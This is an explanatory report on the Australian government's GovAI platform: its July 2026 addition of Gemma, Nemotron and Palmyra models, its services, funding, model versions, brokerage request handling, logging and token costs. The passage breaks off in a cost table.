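# Australia's GovAI platform and the July 2026 addition of Google, Nvidia and Writer models

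## The July 2026 expansion and the platform it enlarged

GovAI is the Australian federal government's shared artificial intelligence (AI) service. The Department of Finance (Finance) runs it for the Australian Public Service (APS), the staff of federal departments and agencies. They can use it to ask commercial AI models questions, practise with them, or build them into government software.

GovAI's range of models grew in mid-2026 from three developers to six, according to *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more*, a late July report by the Australian technology news site iTnews. The additions were Gemma, a set of lightweight open models from Google; Nemotron, which the chipmaker Nvidia promotes for building AI agents; and Palmyra, a line of models for business writing from the company Writer. The platform already had OpenAI's GPT, which works mainly with text, and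 Whisper, which transcribes speech; Anthropic's Claude; and the French company Mistral's Devstral, Voxtral (which iTnews spells "Voxstral") and self-named Mistral models.

### Models, tokens and where the computing happens

A model is a very large set of numbers that a developer has tuned on text, sound or images until a computer can use them for tasks such as answering questions or transcribing recordings. Developers usually release models in families, which are groups of related models that share a name but differ in size, age or purpose. GPT-4o, for example, belongs to the GPT family. iTnews reported only the families, not the specific models, and two models in the same family can differ widely in what they can do and what they cost to run.

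Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer. The model takes in text as tokens, chunks that may be a whole word or part of one, and suppliers charge for both input and output tokens. An official who asks for a summary of a 3,000-word briefing sends about 4,000 tokens, and the summary adds a few hundred.

A person can use a model by typing into a chat window, while a program uses it through an application programming interface, or API, which is a fixed format for sending requests and replies between programs. If an agency's grants system used a language model to draft letters, it would do so through an API, and the official reading the draft might never learn which model wrote it.

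A model is "onshore" if it is hosted in Australia and does its processing there, and "offshore" otherwise. Both conditions matter because a service could store its files in Sydney but send every request to a data centre in Oregon for processing. According to iTnews, Finance requires both hosting and processing in Australia for GovAI's chat service. The API service uses onshore models by default, but an agency can request an offshore one as an exception.

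### What the iTnews report leaves open

iTnews quoted Finance at some length, but only on the rules for the API service and its offshore models. On the additions themselves it gave the names of the families and the developers' own descriptions of them. It did not say on what day the models became available or which versions Finance had chosen. Nor did it say whether each family is in the chat service, in the API service or in both.

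The Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a brief for Senate budget hearings in May, said that agencies could use onshore models from families "including OpenAI, Anthropic, and Mistral". The word "including" means the list may be incomplete, but officials would probably have mentioned Google and Nvidia if those companies' models had been available. The new models were therefore most likely added between late May and late July.

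The model versions are harder to establish, though Finance publishes some of them on its web page about GovAI's API service, *What is the Model Brokerage service?* In June 2026 the page listed GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It did not list Gemma, Nemotron or Palmyra, but it also left out Mistral, whose models Finance had reported as available a month earlier. It included Amazon's Nova models and the developers Cohere and Stability AI, which are missing from iTnews' list. The page may have been out of date, or the lists may count different things, since the May brief covers only onshore models and the web page has no such limit. The increase from three developers to six comes from counting the names in one news report, and the true number of developers behind GovAI may be higher.

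No published document shows which service has which model, though that is probably what matters most to a public servant. GovAI's page on its chat service mentions several models but names none. OECD's *GovAI Chat* (2026), an entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's database of national AI policies, lists the choice of models among the problems the team was still working through. The entry is dated 17 July 2026, but it describes a trial that began in April as still to come, so the text must be older than that date. Anyone in the trial could see which models the service offers by checking the options on the screen.

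The same gap leaves it unclear where the new models run. Models in the chat service must be hosted onshore. Those available to agencies only through the API service probably are too, since onshore hosting is the default there, but it isn't required.

GovAI's training app already used Google's models alongside those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Department of Finance's May brief, but the app accepts only public or made-up data. Gemma appears to be the first Google model family on the platform that public servants can use for official work.

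### The parts of GovAI

Finance runs shared services for the rest of the government. GovAI's website lists several, including GovCMS, the Central Budget Management System and GovTEAMS, an online workspace for public servants. GovTEAMS accounts are also the login for most of GovAI, which has five main parts.

GovAI describes GovAI Chat as an assistant for everyday office tasks, such as drafting emails and briefs, summarising uploaded documents and structuring meeting notes. Users can choose between models, and a cap on tokens limits the cost of each user. The service is still on trial. Its first stage, the alpha, began on 28 April 2026. *Dept of Finance sounds out market for future expansion* (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026) reported that the service was still in alpha on 17 July, and iTnews reported that it was in the second stage, the beta, by late July.

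The Model Brokerage service is the API service, which ordinary public servants never see. An agency's software sends requests to a single government-run address, and the brokerage passes each one to the model the agency asked for. Agencies therefore don't need a separate contract with every developer. GovAI compares this to a centrally managed switchboard.

GovAI Hosting gives an agency's technical staff a whole cloud account, with Microsoft Azure or Amazon Web Services, in which to build AI applications. GovAI recommends Hosting for new applications and the brokerage for adding AI to existing ones, and an agency can use both. Hosting leaves more of the work to the agency, which has to design, build and run its applications. It is mainly for trying things out. OECD's *GovAI Solutions Environment* describes it as a low-cost way to develop and test prototypes before they go into regular use.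 In the sandbox, the environment open to agencies so far, developers may use only public data or synthetic data made up for testing. A second environment, for tests with real data, was undergoing a security assessment in 2026, according to GovAI's page on Hosting.

The Interactive Learning Environment, the training app, has a beginner course on writing prompts, the instructions a user gives a model, and an intermediate course on refining them. According to GovAI, advanced users can change a model's settings and see how its answers change. One setting, temperature, controls how random the model's word choices are.

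The APS AI Library is the least finished of the five. Finance intends it to be a shared collection of AI use cases, templates and other reusable material. In May, it planned to trial a first release with a few agencies from July 2026. An upgraded version, due late in 2026, is meant to store intellectual property that agencies can share with one another. Finance is also working out how to add a register of the security and impact assessments that agencies have completed, presumably to reduce duplicate assessments.

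Each part of GovAI has its own rules on who may use it. At the launch in 2025, the finance minister, Katy Gallagher, announced that every APS employee could get into GovAI with a GovTEAMS login. GovAI Chat is for APS employees who opt in to the trial. GovAI limits its two technical services, Hosting and the Model Brokerage service, to low-risk uses of AI by non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which are bodies that legally form part of the Commonwealth, such as departments. State and territory governments may not use these services, and neither may corporate Commonwealth entities, which are federal bodies with their own legal identity. By Finance's figures there are 104 non-corporate entities and 74 corporate ones, so the limit excludes roughly two in five Commonwealth entities. A contractor working for an eligible agency may be able to get in with a partner account if someone with the authority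 to sign the agreement does so on the agency's behalf.

### From pilot to service

Gallagher agreed to a GovAI pilot in the first half of 2024. GovAI's website dates the decision to May, but the Department of Finance's *GovAI* (2026), a brief for Senate hearings in February 2026, dates it to 23 April and describes it as approval for a limited pilot. Fifty agencies took part in a closed trial from January to July 2025, and on 31 July Finance launched GovAI as an open trial for the whole APS. The Australian Public Service Commission's *GovAI supporting safe and scalable AI use across the APS* gives the reasons for it: public servants had too few secure AI tools, nowhere practical to learn, and too few examples that fitted government work.

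Five weeks after the launch, Hendry's *Finance leaves GovAI door ajar to sovereign models* (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude would be the next model to run on local machines. Marcel Gabriel, the Finance official leading the project, said in an interview for the article that the department wanted to keep the models separate from the software that manages them and from the screens that people use. This separation lets Finance add a new model without rebuilding the rest, and Gabriel expected to "bring as many as we can on board". The July 2026 additions appear to follow that policy.

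On 12 November 2025 Gallagher announced the AI Plan for the Australian Public Service (APS AI Plan). AAP's *Purpose-built public servant chatbot in federal AI push* described it as the first such plan to cover the whole federal government. The plan has fifteen initiatives under the headings of trust, people and tools. The trust initiatives include a committee to advise on high-risk uses of AI. The people initiatives cover training, consultation with staff about changes to their jobs, and a chief AI officer for each agency. GovAI comes under tools, and the plan gave it two tasks.

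One aim was to give every public servant a chat assistant, which led to GovAI Chat. The other was to offer agencies a choice of models for their own software. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Tools*, the plan's chapter on this, promises access to a diverse range of models "without negotiating individual arrangements with commercial vendors". It names one onshore option, OpenAI's GPT, and favours adding others. By May 2026, the onshore options also included models from Anthropic and Mistral.

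A new division of Finance, AI Delivery and Enablement, took charge of carrying out the plan in January 2026. In the May brief, the Department of Finance counted five of the fifteen initiatives as complete and the other ten as under way. One of the five covers hosting and model brokerage, although officials call the brokerage a trial elsewhere in the brief. "Completed" there seems to mean that any eligible agency can now sign up, not that the service is finished. Agencies were also slow to appoint chief AI officers. Less than six weeks before the 30 June deadline, 37 of the 104 non-corporate entities had appointed one.

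### The A$225.2 million

The Australian Government funded the plan a month after the announcement, in its regular December budget update. The *Mid-Year Economic and Fiscal Outlook 2025–26* sets aside A$225.2 million over four years from 2025–26, and A$0.4 million a year after that. (Australian financial years run from July to June.) Almost three quarters of the money is for GovAI.

| Amount (A$ million) | Recipient | Purpose |
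|---|---|---|
| 166.4 | Finance and the Digital Transformation Agency | Expanding GovAI; designing, building and piloting GovAI Chat |
| 28.9 | Finance | A central team to support delivery of the plan |
| 22.1 | Australian Public Service Commission and the Digital Transformation Agency | Training and workforce planning |
| 7.7 | Digital Transformation Agency | AI governance, including the committee on high-risk uses |

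The rows add up to 225.1 because of rounding. The measure funds GovAI for three years, only until June 2028, and everything else for four. Yearly totals rise from A$23.4 million in 2025–26 to A$99.4 million in 2027–28, then drop to A$15.9 million in 2028–29, after the GovAI funding ends.

Finance did not get the A$166.4 million all at once either. It and the Digital Transformation Agency first received A$28.5 million for two years of "initial work and assurance". The government put the other A$137.9 million in the Contingency Reserve, a budget allowance for expected spending not yet assigned to an agency. It wants a further business case and a mid-pilot assessment report before it releases any of that money. iTnews' *Gov backs its own AI adoption with $225m* likened the approach to the way other jurisdictions fund technology programs, in increments as they reach milestones.

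The February brief spells out the test. According to the Department of Finance, the business case has to demonstrate value for money and a fit with the government's priorities, and it has to set out expansion options with their costs. The money would then pay for an expansion phase from November 2026 to June 2028. (In that brief the first instalment is A$28.2 million and the total A$166.1 million, each A$0.3 million below the budget figure, with no explanation of the gap.)

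It is unclear whether the government has released the A$137.9 million. In February it had not. The Department of Finance's May brief gave the full A$166.4 million as a single figure and did not mention a release. Gliddon and Pollock reported that when Finance asked suppliers in July what they could offer a larger GovAI, it made any later stage of the purchase depend on government decisions and future funding. Finance would have had less reason to add that condition if it already had the money.

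So Finance seems to have added the three model families before the expansion money arrived. This is unsurprising, because agencies pay for the tokens they use through the Model Brokerage service, and adding models to it need not cost Finance much. Expanding GovAI Chat from a trial to the whole public service is far more expensive, because Finance covers the costs during the trial.

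## The models added and those already on offer

Anyone can download Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron, and apparently one of Writer's Palmyra models, but not Claude or GPT-4o, the best-known models already on GovAI. This difference matters more to Finance than to officials who use the models through a chat window.

### What "open-weight" means

The numbers that make up a model are called its parameters, or weights. The developer of an open-weight model has published all of them, so anyone who accepts the licence can download the model, run it on their own or rented computers, and train it further on their own documents. The developer takes no part in this and never sees the questions or answers.

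Open-source software comes with its source code, the instructions that programmers wrote, so other programmers can read it, correct it and rebuild the program. Nobody can read the billions of weights in an open-weight model that way. Rebuilding the model would take the training data, the training code and a great deal of computing power, and many developers of open-weight models publish only the weights. People often confuse the terms "open-source" and "open-weight". GovAI lists unnamed "open-source models" on Microsoft Azure among the options for its Hosting customers, and probably means open-weight ones.

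The developer of a closed model such as Claude keeps the weights private. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs copies of Claude in its data centres, some of them in Australia, but its customers can only send requests to those copies. Customers can also use open-weight models such as Gemma through AWS, and an agency that did so would notice little difference from using Claude. But with an open-weight model, Finance gains the option of moving it to other computers one day.

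That option depends on having the hardware. To estimate the memory a model needs, multiply its number of parameters by the bytes that each one takes up. Gemma 4 31B, the largest current Gemma, has 30.7 billion parameters. Developers commonly publish weights as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each:

30.7 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 61.4 billion bytes, or about 61 gigabytes

The model also needs working space for the text it is processing. It would fit on one data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, but not on an office laptop. Rounding the weights to 4 bits each, or half a byte, shrinks them to about 15 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer can hold, but the rounding usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. So a department could run one copy of Gemma fairly cheaply, but serving thousands of public servants at once would take many more processors.

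### Gemma, which is not Gemini

Gemini is Google's flagship model family, and Google keeps its weights private. Gemma is a family of smaller models built from the same research, whose weights Google releases for free. Of the two, iTnews reported only Gemma as an addition to GovAI. Public servants can use the public version of Gemini outside GovAI. According to the Department of Finance, federal guidance from October 2025 supports using it for information up to OFFICIAL, the lowest of the three levels relevant to GovAI.

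The current generation, Gemma 4, came out in 2026. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads of Gemma models since the first release and over 100,000 variants made by other people. Google released Gemma 4 under the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter and pass on the model, commercially or not, if they keep the accompanying notices. Earlier versions had a more restrictive Google licence, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing*. The weights of both generations are open.

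Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* model card (the technical description a developer publishes with a model) lists five sizes. E2B and E4B are meant for phones and laptops, and 12B, 26B A4B and 31B are larger. All five accept text and images and produce only text. E2B, E4B and 12B also accept sound, but no more than 30 seconds of it, so software would have to cut a one-hour meeting into at least 120 pieces. The three larger sizes can take in up to 256,000 tokens at once, or roughly 190,000 words.

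The name "26B A4B" refers to a mixture-of-experts design. Much of the model consists of 128 small networks, called experts, and for each token the model uses only eight of them plus one that is always on. It has to keep all 25.2 billion parameters in memory but uses only 3.8 billion for each token. It therefore needs nearly as much memory as the 31B version but runs several times faster.

Google DeepMind lists drafting, summarising, chatbots and extracting data from images among Gemma 4's intended uses, which are close to those of GovAI Chat. The model's main training data stops at January 2025, so without a search tool it probably couldn't identify the winner of the May 2025 federal election.

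Google DeepMind's test results show a large jump between generations:

| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4% | 84.3% |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench v6) | 29.1% | 80.0% |
| Customer-service tasks using other software (Tau2) | 16.2% | 76.9% |
| Finding passages in a very long text (MRCR v2) | 13.5% | 66.4% |
| Errors in reading documents (OmniDocBench; lower is better) | 0.365 | 0.131 |

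Some of the gap comes from Gemma 4's new ability to write out its reasoning before it answers, since the Gemma 3 scores are for answers without that step. But even E4B, which is small enough for a laptop, scored 58.6% on the science questions and beat the old 27B model. Which generation GovAI has therefore makes a real difference.

### Nemotron

Nvidia makes the chips that run much of the world's AI, and good free models presumably help it sell more of them. Nvidia's *LLM Info* summary, last updated in August 2026, describes Nemotron as a family of open-weight models for reasoning, visual understanding, retrieval (finding relevant documents), speech and safety, so the name could refer to several different tools.

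Nvidia publishes more about its models than Google does. Along with the weights, it releases training data, training recipes, and the practice environments in which the models learn by trial and error. Outside researchers can therefore check at least some of what a Nemotron model learned from. For Gemma, Google DeepMind gives only general categories of training data, such as web documents, code and images.

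NVIDIA (2025) announced the current generation, Nemotron 3, as three mixture-of-experts models: Nano, Super and Ultra. Nano has about 30 billion parameters. Super has 120 billion, of which 12 billion are active for each token, and it was the fastest model of its size when it came out, according to *Open-Source Speed Demon*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Ultra is far larger, with 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. It accepts and produces only text, in twelve languages, and can take in up to a million tokens. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Ultra scored highest among American open-weight models on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At two bytes per parameter, its weights would take up 1,100 gigabytes and need fourteen 80-gigabyte processors. Nvidia also offers a version compressed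 to about 4 bits per parameter, which would need at least four.

Nvidia released Ultra on 4 June 2026, about seven weeks before the iTnews report, according to its model card (NVIDIA, 2026). The licence, OpenMDW 1.1, was written for AI models and covers the published data and code as well as the weights. Nvidia recommends Ultra for analysing long documents, answering questions from a set of retrieved documents, and agents. In an agent, a model works through a task in several steps and uses other programs to complete it. An agent might read an application, look up the applicant's record and draft a decision for an official to check.

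### Palmyra

Writer sells AI to businesses. AWS's *Writer* lists three Palmyra models on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that runs models from many developers. Palmyra X4 is for business writing and other office work. Palmyra X5 is for reasoning, coding and agents. Palmyra Vision 7B reads images.

Only some Palmyra models are open. Amazon's press statement for the launch of X5 in April 2025, *Writer releases new adaptive reasoning LLM Palmyra X5 with 1M context window*, described Palmyra as a mixture of open-source, proprietary and specialist models. Writer does not appear to have published the weights of X4 or X5, so agencies would have to use them through Writer or a cloud company. Vision 7B does appear to be open-weight. *Palmyra Vision 7B*, an unofficial copy of Writer's model card, includes instructions for loading the weights on one's own computer, though confirmation from Writer would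 be better.

X5's main selling point was a context window of a million tokens, but the version on Bedrock takes only 128,000, according to AWS's *Palmyra X5*. It accepts only text, and AWS will withdraw it on 21 March 2027. AWS will withdraw X4 on 9 March 2027, according to its *Palmyra X4*. If GovAI added either model, Finance will soon need a replacement.

Vision 7B reached Bedrock in March 2026. AWS's *Palmyra Vision 7B from Writer now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) suggests using it on handwritten forms, claims and clinical notes, on charts and dashboards, and to describe images for people who cannot see them. Many agencies have work like this, but the model is small and limited to 4,000 tokens, so it suits single pages better than long files. On eleven academic tests it averaged 78.3, against 78.5 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this comparison slightly overstates how well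 Vision 7B performs against newer models.

### Which versions GovAI probably has

The models Bedrock offers in Sydney are the best clue to which versions GovAI added, because Finance needs models that run in Australia and GovAI already gets Claude through Bedrock.

On 12 February 2026 AWS added a batch of open-weight models to its Sydney data centres. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for the latest open-weight models in Asia Pacific* (2026) lists their developers as Google, Nvidia, Mistral and OpenAI, and three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI. In July, iTnews's list of GovAI models included the first four developers and none of the Chinese ones. It looks very much as if Finance reviewed the models that AWS already ran in Sydney and approved those from American and French developers, but this is an inference that nobody at Finance has confirmed.

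If it is right, AWS's *Regional availability by models* narrows down the versions. The table gives the position on 1 November 2026:

| Model | Open weights? | On Bedrock in Sydney? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B, 12B and 27B) | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 4 | Yes | No |
| Nemotron Nano (three models) and Nemotron 3 Super | Yes | Yes |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Yes | No |
| Palmyra Vision 7B | Apparently | No, but it was in July |
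| Palmyra X4 and X5 | Apparently not | No |

So GovAI's Gemma is probably Gemma 3, the generation with the much lower scores. Its Nemotron is probably either Super or one of the Nano models. Both families would have been in Sydney for more than five months when iTnews reported them.

It is less clear which Palmyra model GovAI added. iTnews described it with Writer's own line about business writing, which fits Palmyra X4. But AWS offers X4 and X5 only in the United States, and GovAI Chat accepts only models that run in Australia. In early July 2026, the only Palmyra model AWS ran in Australia was the image reader, in Sydney and Melbourne, according to AWS's *Palmyra Vision 7B*. By November, AWS listed it only in the United States. GovAI's Palmyra is either a small image reader that AWS has since stopped running in Australia, or a writing model that agencies can reach offshore, as an exception,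 through the Model Brokerage service.

GovAI uses Azure as well as AWS, and Finance could also rent processors in Australia and run any open-weight model itself, including Gemma 4. It does not seem to have done much of this by July. Gliddon and Pollock reported that Finance was then asking suppliers for platforms to manage both leading commercial models and "hosted open-source models".

### What was already there, and what is new

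GovAI already had GPT, Claude and Mistral's general models, any of which can draft a brief or summarise a report. The largest of Mistral's general models on Bedrock is Mistral Large 3. GovAI recommends GPT-4o for complex tasks and the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo for routine, high-volume work. Claude is strong at reasoning and writing code, and Devstral is Mistral's specialist programming model. GovAI also offers embedding models, which turn a passage into a list of numbers so that software can find other passages with a similar meaning.

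There were two options for speech. Besides Whisper, GovAI had Mistral's Voxtral, which can also answer questions about what the speakers said.

Some of the models GovAI offered before the July additions were open-weight too. OpenAI published Whisper's weights in 2022. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025) lists Mistral Large 3 and Voxtral, and Mistral has released the weights of Devstral. OpenAI's gpt-oss language models are also open-weight and run in Sydney, but GPT-4o and every version of Claude are closed.

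The added models mostly do the same types of task as those already on the platform. Gemma drafts and summarises, as four or five other models there do. GPT-4o and Claude could already read images. If GovAI had Gemma 4, the 30-second limit on its speech feature would make it a poor substitute for Whisper. Palmyra X4 specialises in business writing, but any general model can write a business letter, and independent evidence that X4 does it better is hard to find.

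Of the added models, Nemotron comes closest to offering something new. Developers can already build agents with GPT or Claude, but Nemotron is unusual in coming with its training data, which an agency might value if it had to explain an automated system to an auditor or a court. The family also includes safety models, which check what goes into and comes out of another model. Agencies using the Model Brokerage service must provide such checks themselves, so a ready-made safety model would be a new kind of tool on the platform. The safety models are not among the four Nemotron models that AWS runs in Sydney, so Finance probably did not include them.

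The more practical gain may be access to small models. A department sorting 200,000 public submissions by topic doesn't need the most capable model, and a small Gemma or Nemotron can probably do the job faster and for less money. Mistral already had small models on Bedrock, though it is unclear whether GovAI offered them.

### Lists that do not match

Finance and iTnews have between them produced four lists of the developers whose models agencies can use:

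| Developer | Finance's May brief (onshore models) | Brokerage page, June | Hosting page | iTnews, late July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Google | No | No | No | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | No | Yes |
| Writer | No | No | No | Yes |
| Amazon | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes | Yes | No |
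| Stability AI | No | Yes | Yes | No |

That makes nine developers, and only OpenAI and Anthropic appear on every list. The two GovAI pages match, apart from the unnamed "open-source models" on the Hosting page. They may have been written at the same time and not updated when Mistral was added.

Stability AI is missing because AWS runs its image generators only in the United States, and Finance's list covers onshore models. Location doesn't explain the absence of Amazon and the Canadian company Cohere, since AWS runs several of Amazon's Nova models and embedding models from Cohere in Sydney. Finance may have left them out of the May brief because it was giving only the major families as examples. It is harder to guess why iTnews left them out. Finance may have dropped them, or may have given the journalist a list of its most prominent models.

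The training app, which the table does not cover, already had Google models in May, but Finance did not specify whether they were Gemini or Gemma. If they were Gemma, the change in July was in how public servants could use the models.

Sophie Wright, the GovAI product manager at Finance, wrote in a blog post during the trial that GovAI Chat users could choose between models "like Claude, ChatGPT and Mistral", and that Finance was considering others. These models come from the same three developers as those in the May brief. Some of the July additions may well be models that Finance was considering at the time.

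### How far behind the versions are

Most of the GPT and Claude versions on the brokerage page were already old in June 2026. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 from 2024, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from September 2025. By 1 November AWS was selling GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which are far more capable. Anthropic had also released three models newer than 4.5 in its mid-priced Sonnet line. The difference between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 gives some idea of how much models can improve in one generation, and GPT-4o is about two generations behind GPT-6.

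AWS also retires old model versions. Its end date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30 July 2026, within days of the iTnews report, and its end date for Claude 4.5 Sonnet is 8 April 2027. An agency that has built software around one of these models has to move to another before the end date and retest the software.

GovAI says on the brokerage page that the latest versions may arrive late because it offers Australian-hosted models under specific agreements and puts security and compliance first. This is a good explanation of the lag for the most advanced models. Australian customers can use GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on Bedrock only through global routing, which may send a request to almost any country where AWS has data centres. Finance could not put them in GovAI Chat on those terms.

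Location explains only part of the delay. By November, AWS could run Claude Opus 5.5, also far newer than anything on the June list, entirely within its Melbourne data centres. That left only Finance's agreements and security checks to complete, unless Finance had already added newer versions and not updated the page.

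## How the Model Brokerage service connects agency software to a model

The Model Brokerage service is a gateway that checks requests from agencies' software and passes them on. It runs no models itself, and forwards requests for GPT to Microsoft Azure and requests for Claude to AWS. GovAI calls the service "AI Model Access" in its comparison of technical services.

A federal agency that wants to use a commercial model can also do so in three other ways:

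| Route | Who or what sends the request | What the agency sets up | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Brokerage service | The agency's software | A connection to one gateway | The agency, for tokens |
| GovAI Chat | A public servant typing in a chat window | Staff logins, with Finance's help | Finance, during the trial |
| GovAI Hosting | Software that the agency builds in a cloud account | The whole application | The agency, for tokens, storage, data transfer and other cloud resources |
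| Direct contract | The agency's software | A contract, security checks and a connection for each supplier | The agency, at the price it negotiates |

A direct contract gives an agency the most control, and probably the newest models soonest. The Department of Finance said in its May brief that the brokerage reduces procurement, cost and deployment times, but gave no figures. The saving is probably largest for an agency that wants models from several developers. An agency that needs only one model and already has a contract for it has less to gain.

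### What happens to a request

An agency might use its grants system to draft letters to unsuccessful applicants. When an official presses a button, the system assembles a request containing an instruction to write the letter, the applicant's details and the reasons for the decision. The request also specifies a model, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The system adds its API key, a long secret string that works as a password for software, and sends everything to the brokerage.

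The brokerage checks the key and confirms that the request came from an internet (IP) address the agency registered when it joined. Programmers sometimes publish API keys by accident in code they share online. The address check would prevent a thief who found this key from using it on a home computer. But the two checks do little against an intruder who has broken into the grants system itself, because the intruder's requests would carry the right key and come from the right address.

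Because of the rule on addresses, the agency's application needs a fixed outgoing address, which many cloud applications lack until an engineer sets one up. The rule also means that a developer testing the connection from home has to go through the agency's network.

Next, the brokerage checks permissions. GovAI does not define these, but they presumably determine which models the agency may use, since an offshore model needs separate approval. The agency is responsible for filtering content. The OECD entry on GovAI's technical services describes the brokerage as passing only "approved traffic", but this does not mean that it checks content. If the grants system sent the wrong applicant's file, the request would still go through because the key, address and model would all be valid.

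The brokerage does not choose the model, although GovAI describes it as routing requests to "the right model". AWS, by contrast, sells a feature that predicts which model in a family will handle each request best, so that easy requests can go to a cheaper model. This can cut costs by up to 30%, according to *Amazon Bedrock*, AWS's price list for its model service. Finance may want something similar for GovAI Chat. Gliddon and Pollock reported that Finance's July notice to suppliers mentioned possible switching between models based on what the user typed.

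AWS then runs Claude on the request, and the answer returns through the brokerage to the grants system, which shows the official a draft. The model keeps no memory of the exchange, so if the official wants a warmer tone, the system has to send the draft back with the new instruction, and the agency pays for those tokens again.

HTTPS, the encryption that protects online banking, protects the request on its way. GovAI calls this "end-to-end encryption", but not in the sense many people know from messaging apps, where nobody between the sender and the recipient can read the message. The key travels inside the encrypted request, so the gateway has to decrypt the request to check the key. Finance could therefore technically read requests as they pass through, although it doesn't store their text by default.

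### What the log keeps

GovAI says that by default the service logs only metadata, namely the time, the model and the token counts. Earlier on the same page, in a comparison with public AI tools, it promises "Full logging of all API calls" and a "complete audit trail". These statements seem to conflict, but both can be true if "full" means that every call is recorded, even if each record contains little.

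For the grants letter, the record might show a request to Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 10:42 am on 9 September, with 1,900 tokens in and 410 out. Agencies pay for their own tokens, so the brokerage must also have some way to link each call to the agency that made it.

An auditor could use records like this to count an agency's calls, see which models it used and when, and check its bill. The auditor could also spot signs of some kinds of misuse, such as a burst of requests at 3 am or a 60,000-token request from a system that normally sends a page or two.

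The auditor could not read the instruction, the applicant's details or the letter. Suppose the applicant complains that the letter gave a false reason for the refusal. The brokerage's record would show only that the grants system had sent a request to a model that morning. The auditor couldn't tell from it whether the model invented the reason, the official added it, or it was already in the agency's data. The record probably wouldn't identify the official, because the API key belongs to the application. The auditor also couldn't repeat the request without its text. Even with the text, the model might produce a different letter, because its choice of words is usually partly random.

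To answer the complaint, the agency would need its own records of the request, the draft, the final letter and the official who approved it. Storing the exact time of each call would also help an auditor match the agency's records to the brokerage's. Agencies can ask GovAI for additional logging for audit purposes, but GovAI's public description doesn't cover what it would include or how long Finance would keep it. An agency should settle both points before its application goes live, because it can't later recover text that wasn't stored.

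There is a good case for keeping so little centrally, because a log of every request would put personal and sensitive information from many agencies in one place, where a single break-in could expose all of it. The agency also has the case file, which an auditor would need to understand the letter. GovAI Chat keeps more because it lets users return to their earlier chats.

### How an agency joins

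Before applying, an agency needs a low-risk use for AI, GovTEAMS logins, an accountable senior official, a technical lead to manage its API subscriptions, and the support of its IT security team. The senior official must be at Senior Executive Service Band 1 or above. Band 1 is the lowest of the three senior executive ranks, and its members typically run a branch of a department.

The most important condition is probably that the use be low-risk. For Hosting, GovAI refers agencies to a risk matrix from the Digital Transformation Agency, and the same matrix probably applies to the brokerage. A tool that summarises documents for an official to check would most likely pass, but one that decides who receives a welfare payment most likely would not, regardless of how good its model is.

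The agency first enquires through GovAI's website, then submits an expression of interest that describes the use and how the software will connect. After a meeting about the technical requirements, the senior official signs a memorandum of understanding with Finance. The agreement presumably takes this form because departments are legally parts of the same Commonwealth and can't really contract with one another. GovAI then issues the API key and registers the application's addresses.

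How long this takes is unclear. GovAI lists the set-up time for Hosting as five business days after the agreements are signed, but lists the brokerage's as "Reduced to half", without explaining half of what. If it means half of five days, the technical work is quick, and most of the wait will be for the risk assessment and the signature.

### Paying by the token or by reserved capacity

During the pilot, agencies have no upfront costs. The simpler way to pay is by the token, at a rate GovAI sets for each model to reflect what the provider charges. GovAI recommends this option for prototypes and uneven workloads, and an agency pays nothing for a month in which it sends no requests.

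Alternatively, an agency can reserve capacity. It commits to a certain amount of use in exchange for a lower rate and priority at busy times, but risks paying for capacity it doesn't need. For illustration, suppose a commitment to 100 million tokens a month earned a 30% discount. The agency would owe the normal price of 70 million tokens every month, so paying by the token would be cheaper in any month when it used fewer than that. GovAI has not published its actual discounts or minimum commitments.

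AWS sells access to its models in much the same two ways, plus two further options, according to AWS's *Gemma 3 12B IT*. For Gemma, customers can pay 75% more for faster answers, or half price for work that can wait. The half-price option would suit summarising a backlog of documents overnight, but GovAI doesn't mention it, so an agency would have to ask whether the brokerage offers it.

### What 1,000 summaries would cost

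GovAI's rates for individual models are not public either. The providers' list prices are the best available guide, although Finance may have negotiated discounts or may add its own costs.

An agency might want a 500-token summary of each of 1,000 documents that are 8,000 tokens (about 6,000 words) long. The job would use 8 million input tokens and 0.5 million output tokens.

For the large model, take Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the newest Claude on GovAI's June list. On AWS it costs US$3.30 per million input tokens and US$16.50 per million output tokens if the customer limits where the processing happens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026):

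8 × US$3.30 + 0.5 × US$16.50 = US$26.40 + US$8.25 = US$34.65

For the small model, take Gemma 3 12B, which AWS runs in Sydney for US$0.0927 per million input tokens and US$0.2987 per million output tokens:

8 × US$0.0927 + 0.5 × US$0.2987 = US$0.74 + US$0.15 = US$0.89

The large model costs about 39 times as much. Input accounts for most of the cost in both cases because a summary is much shorter than its source. The output price would matter more for a job that turned short notes into long letters.

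Other models from the families on GovAI would cost the following for the same job, at the list prices AWS charged in August 2026:

| Model | Input price (US$ per million tokens) | Output price (US$ per million tokens) | Cost of the job (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 5.50 | 27.50 | 57.75 |
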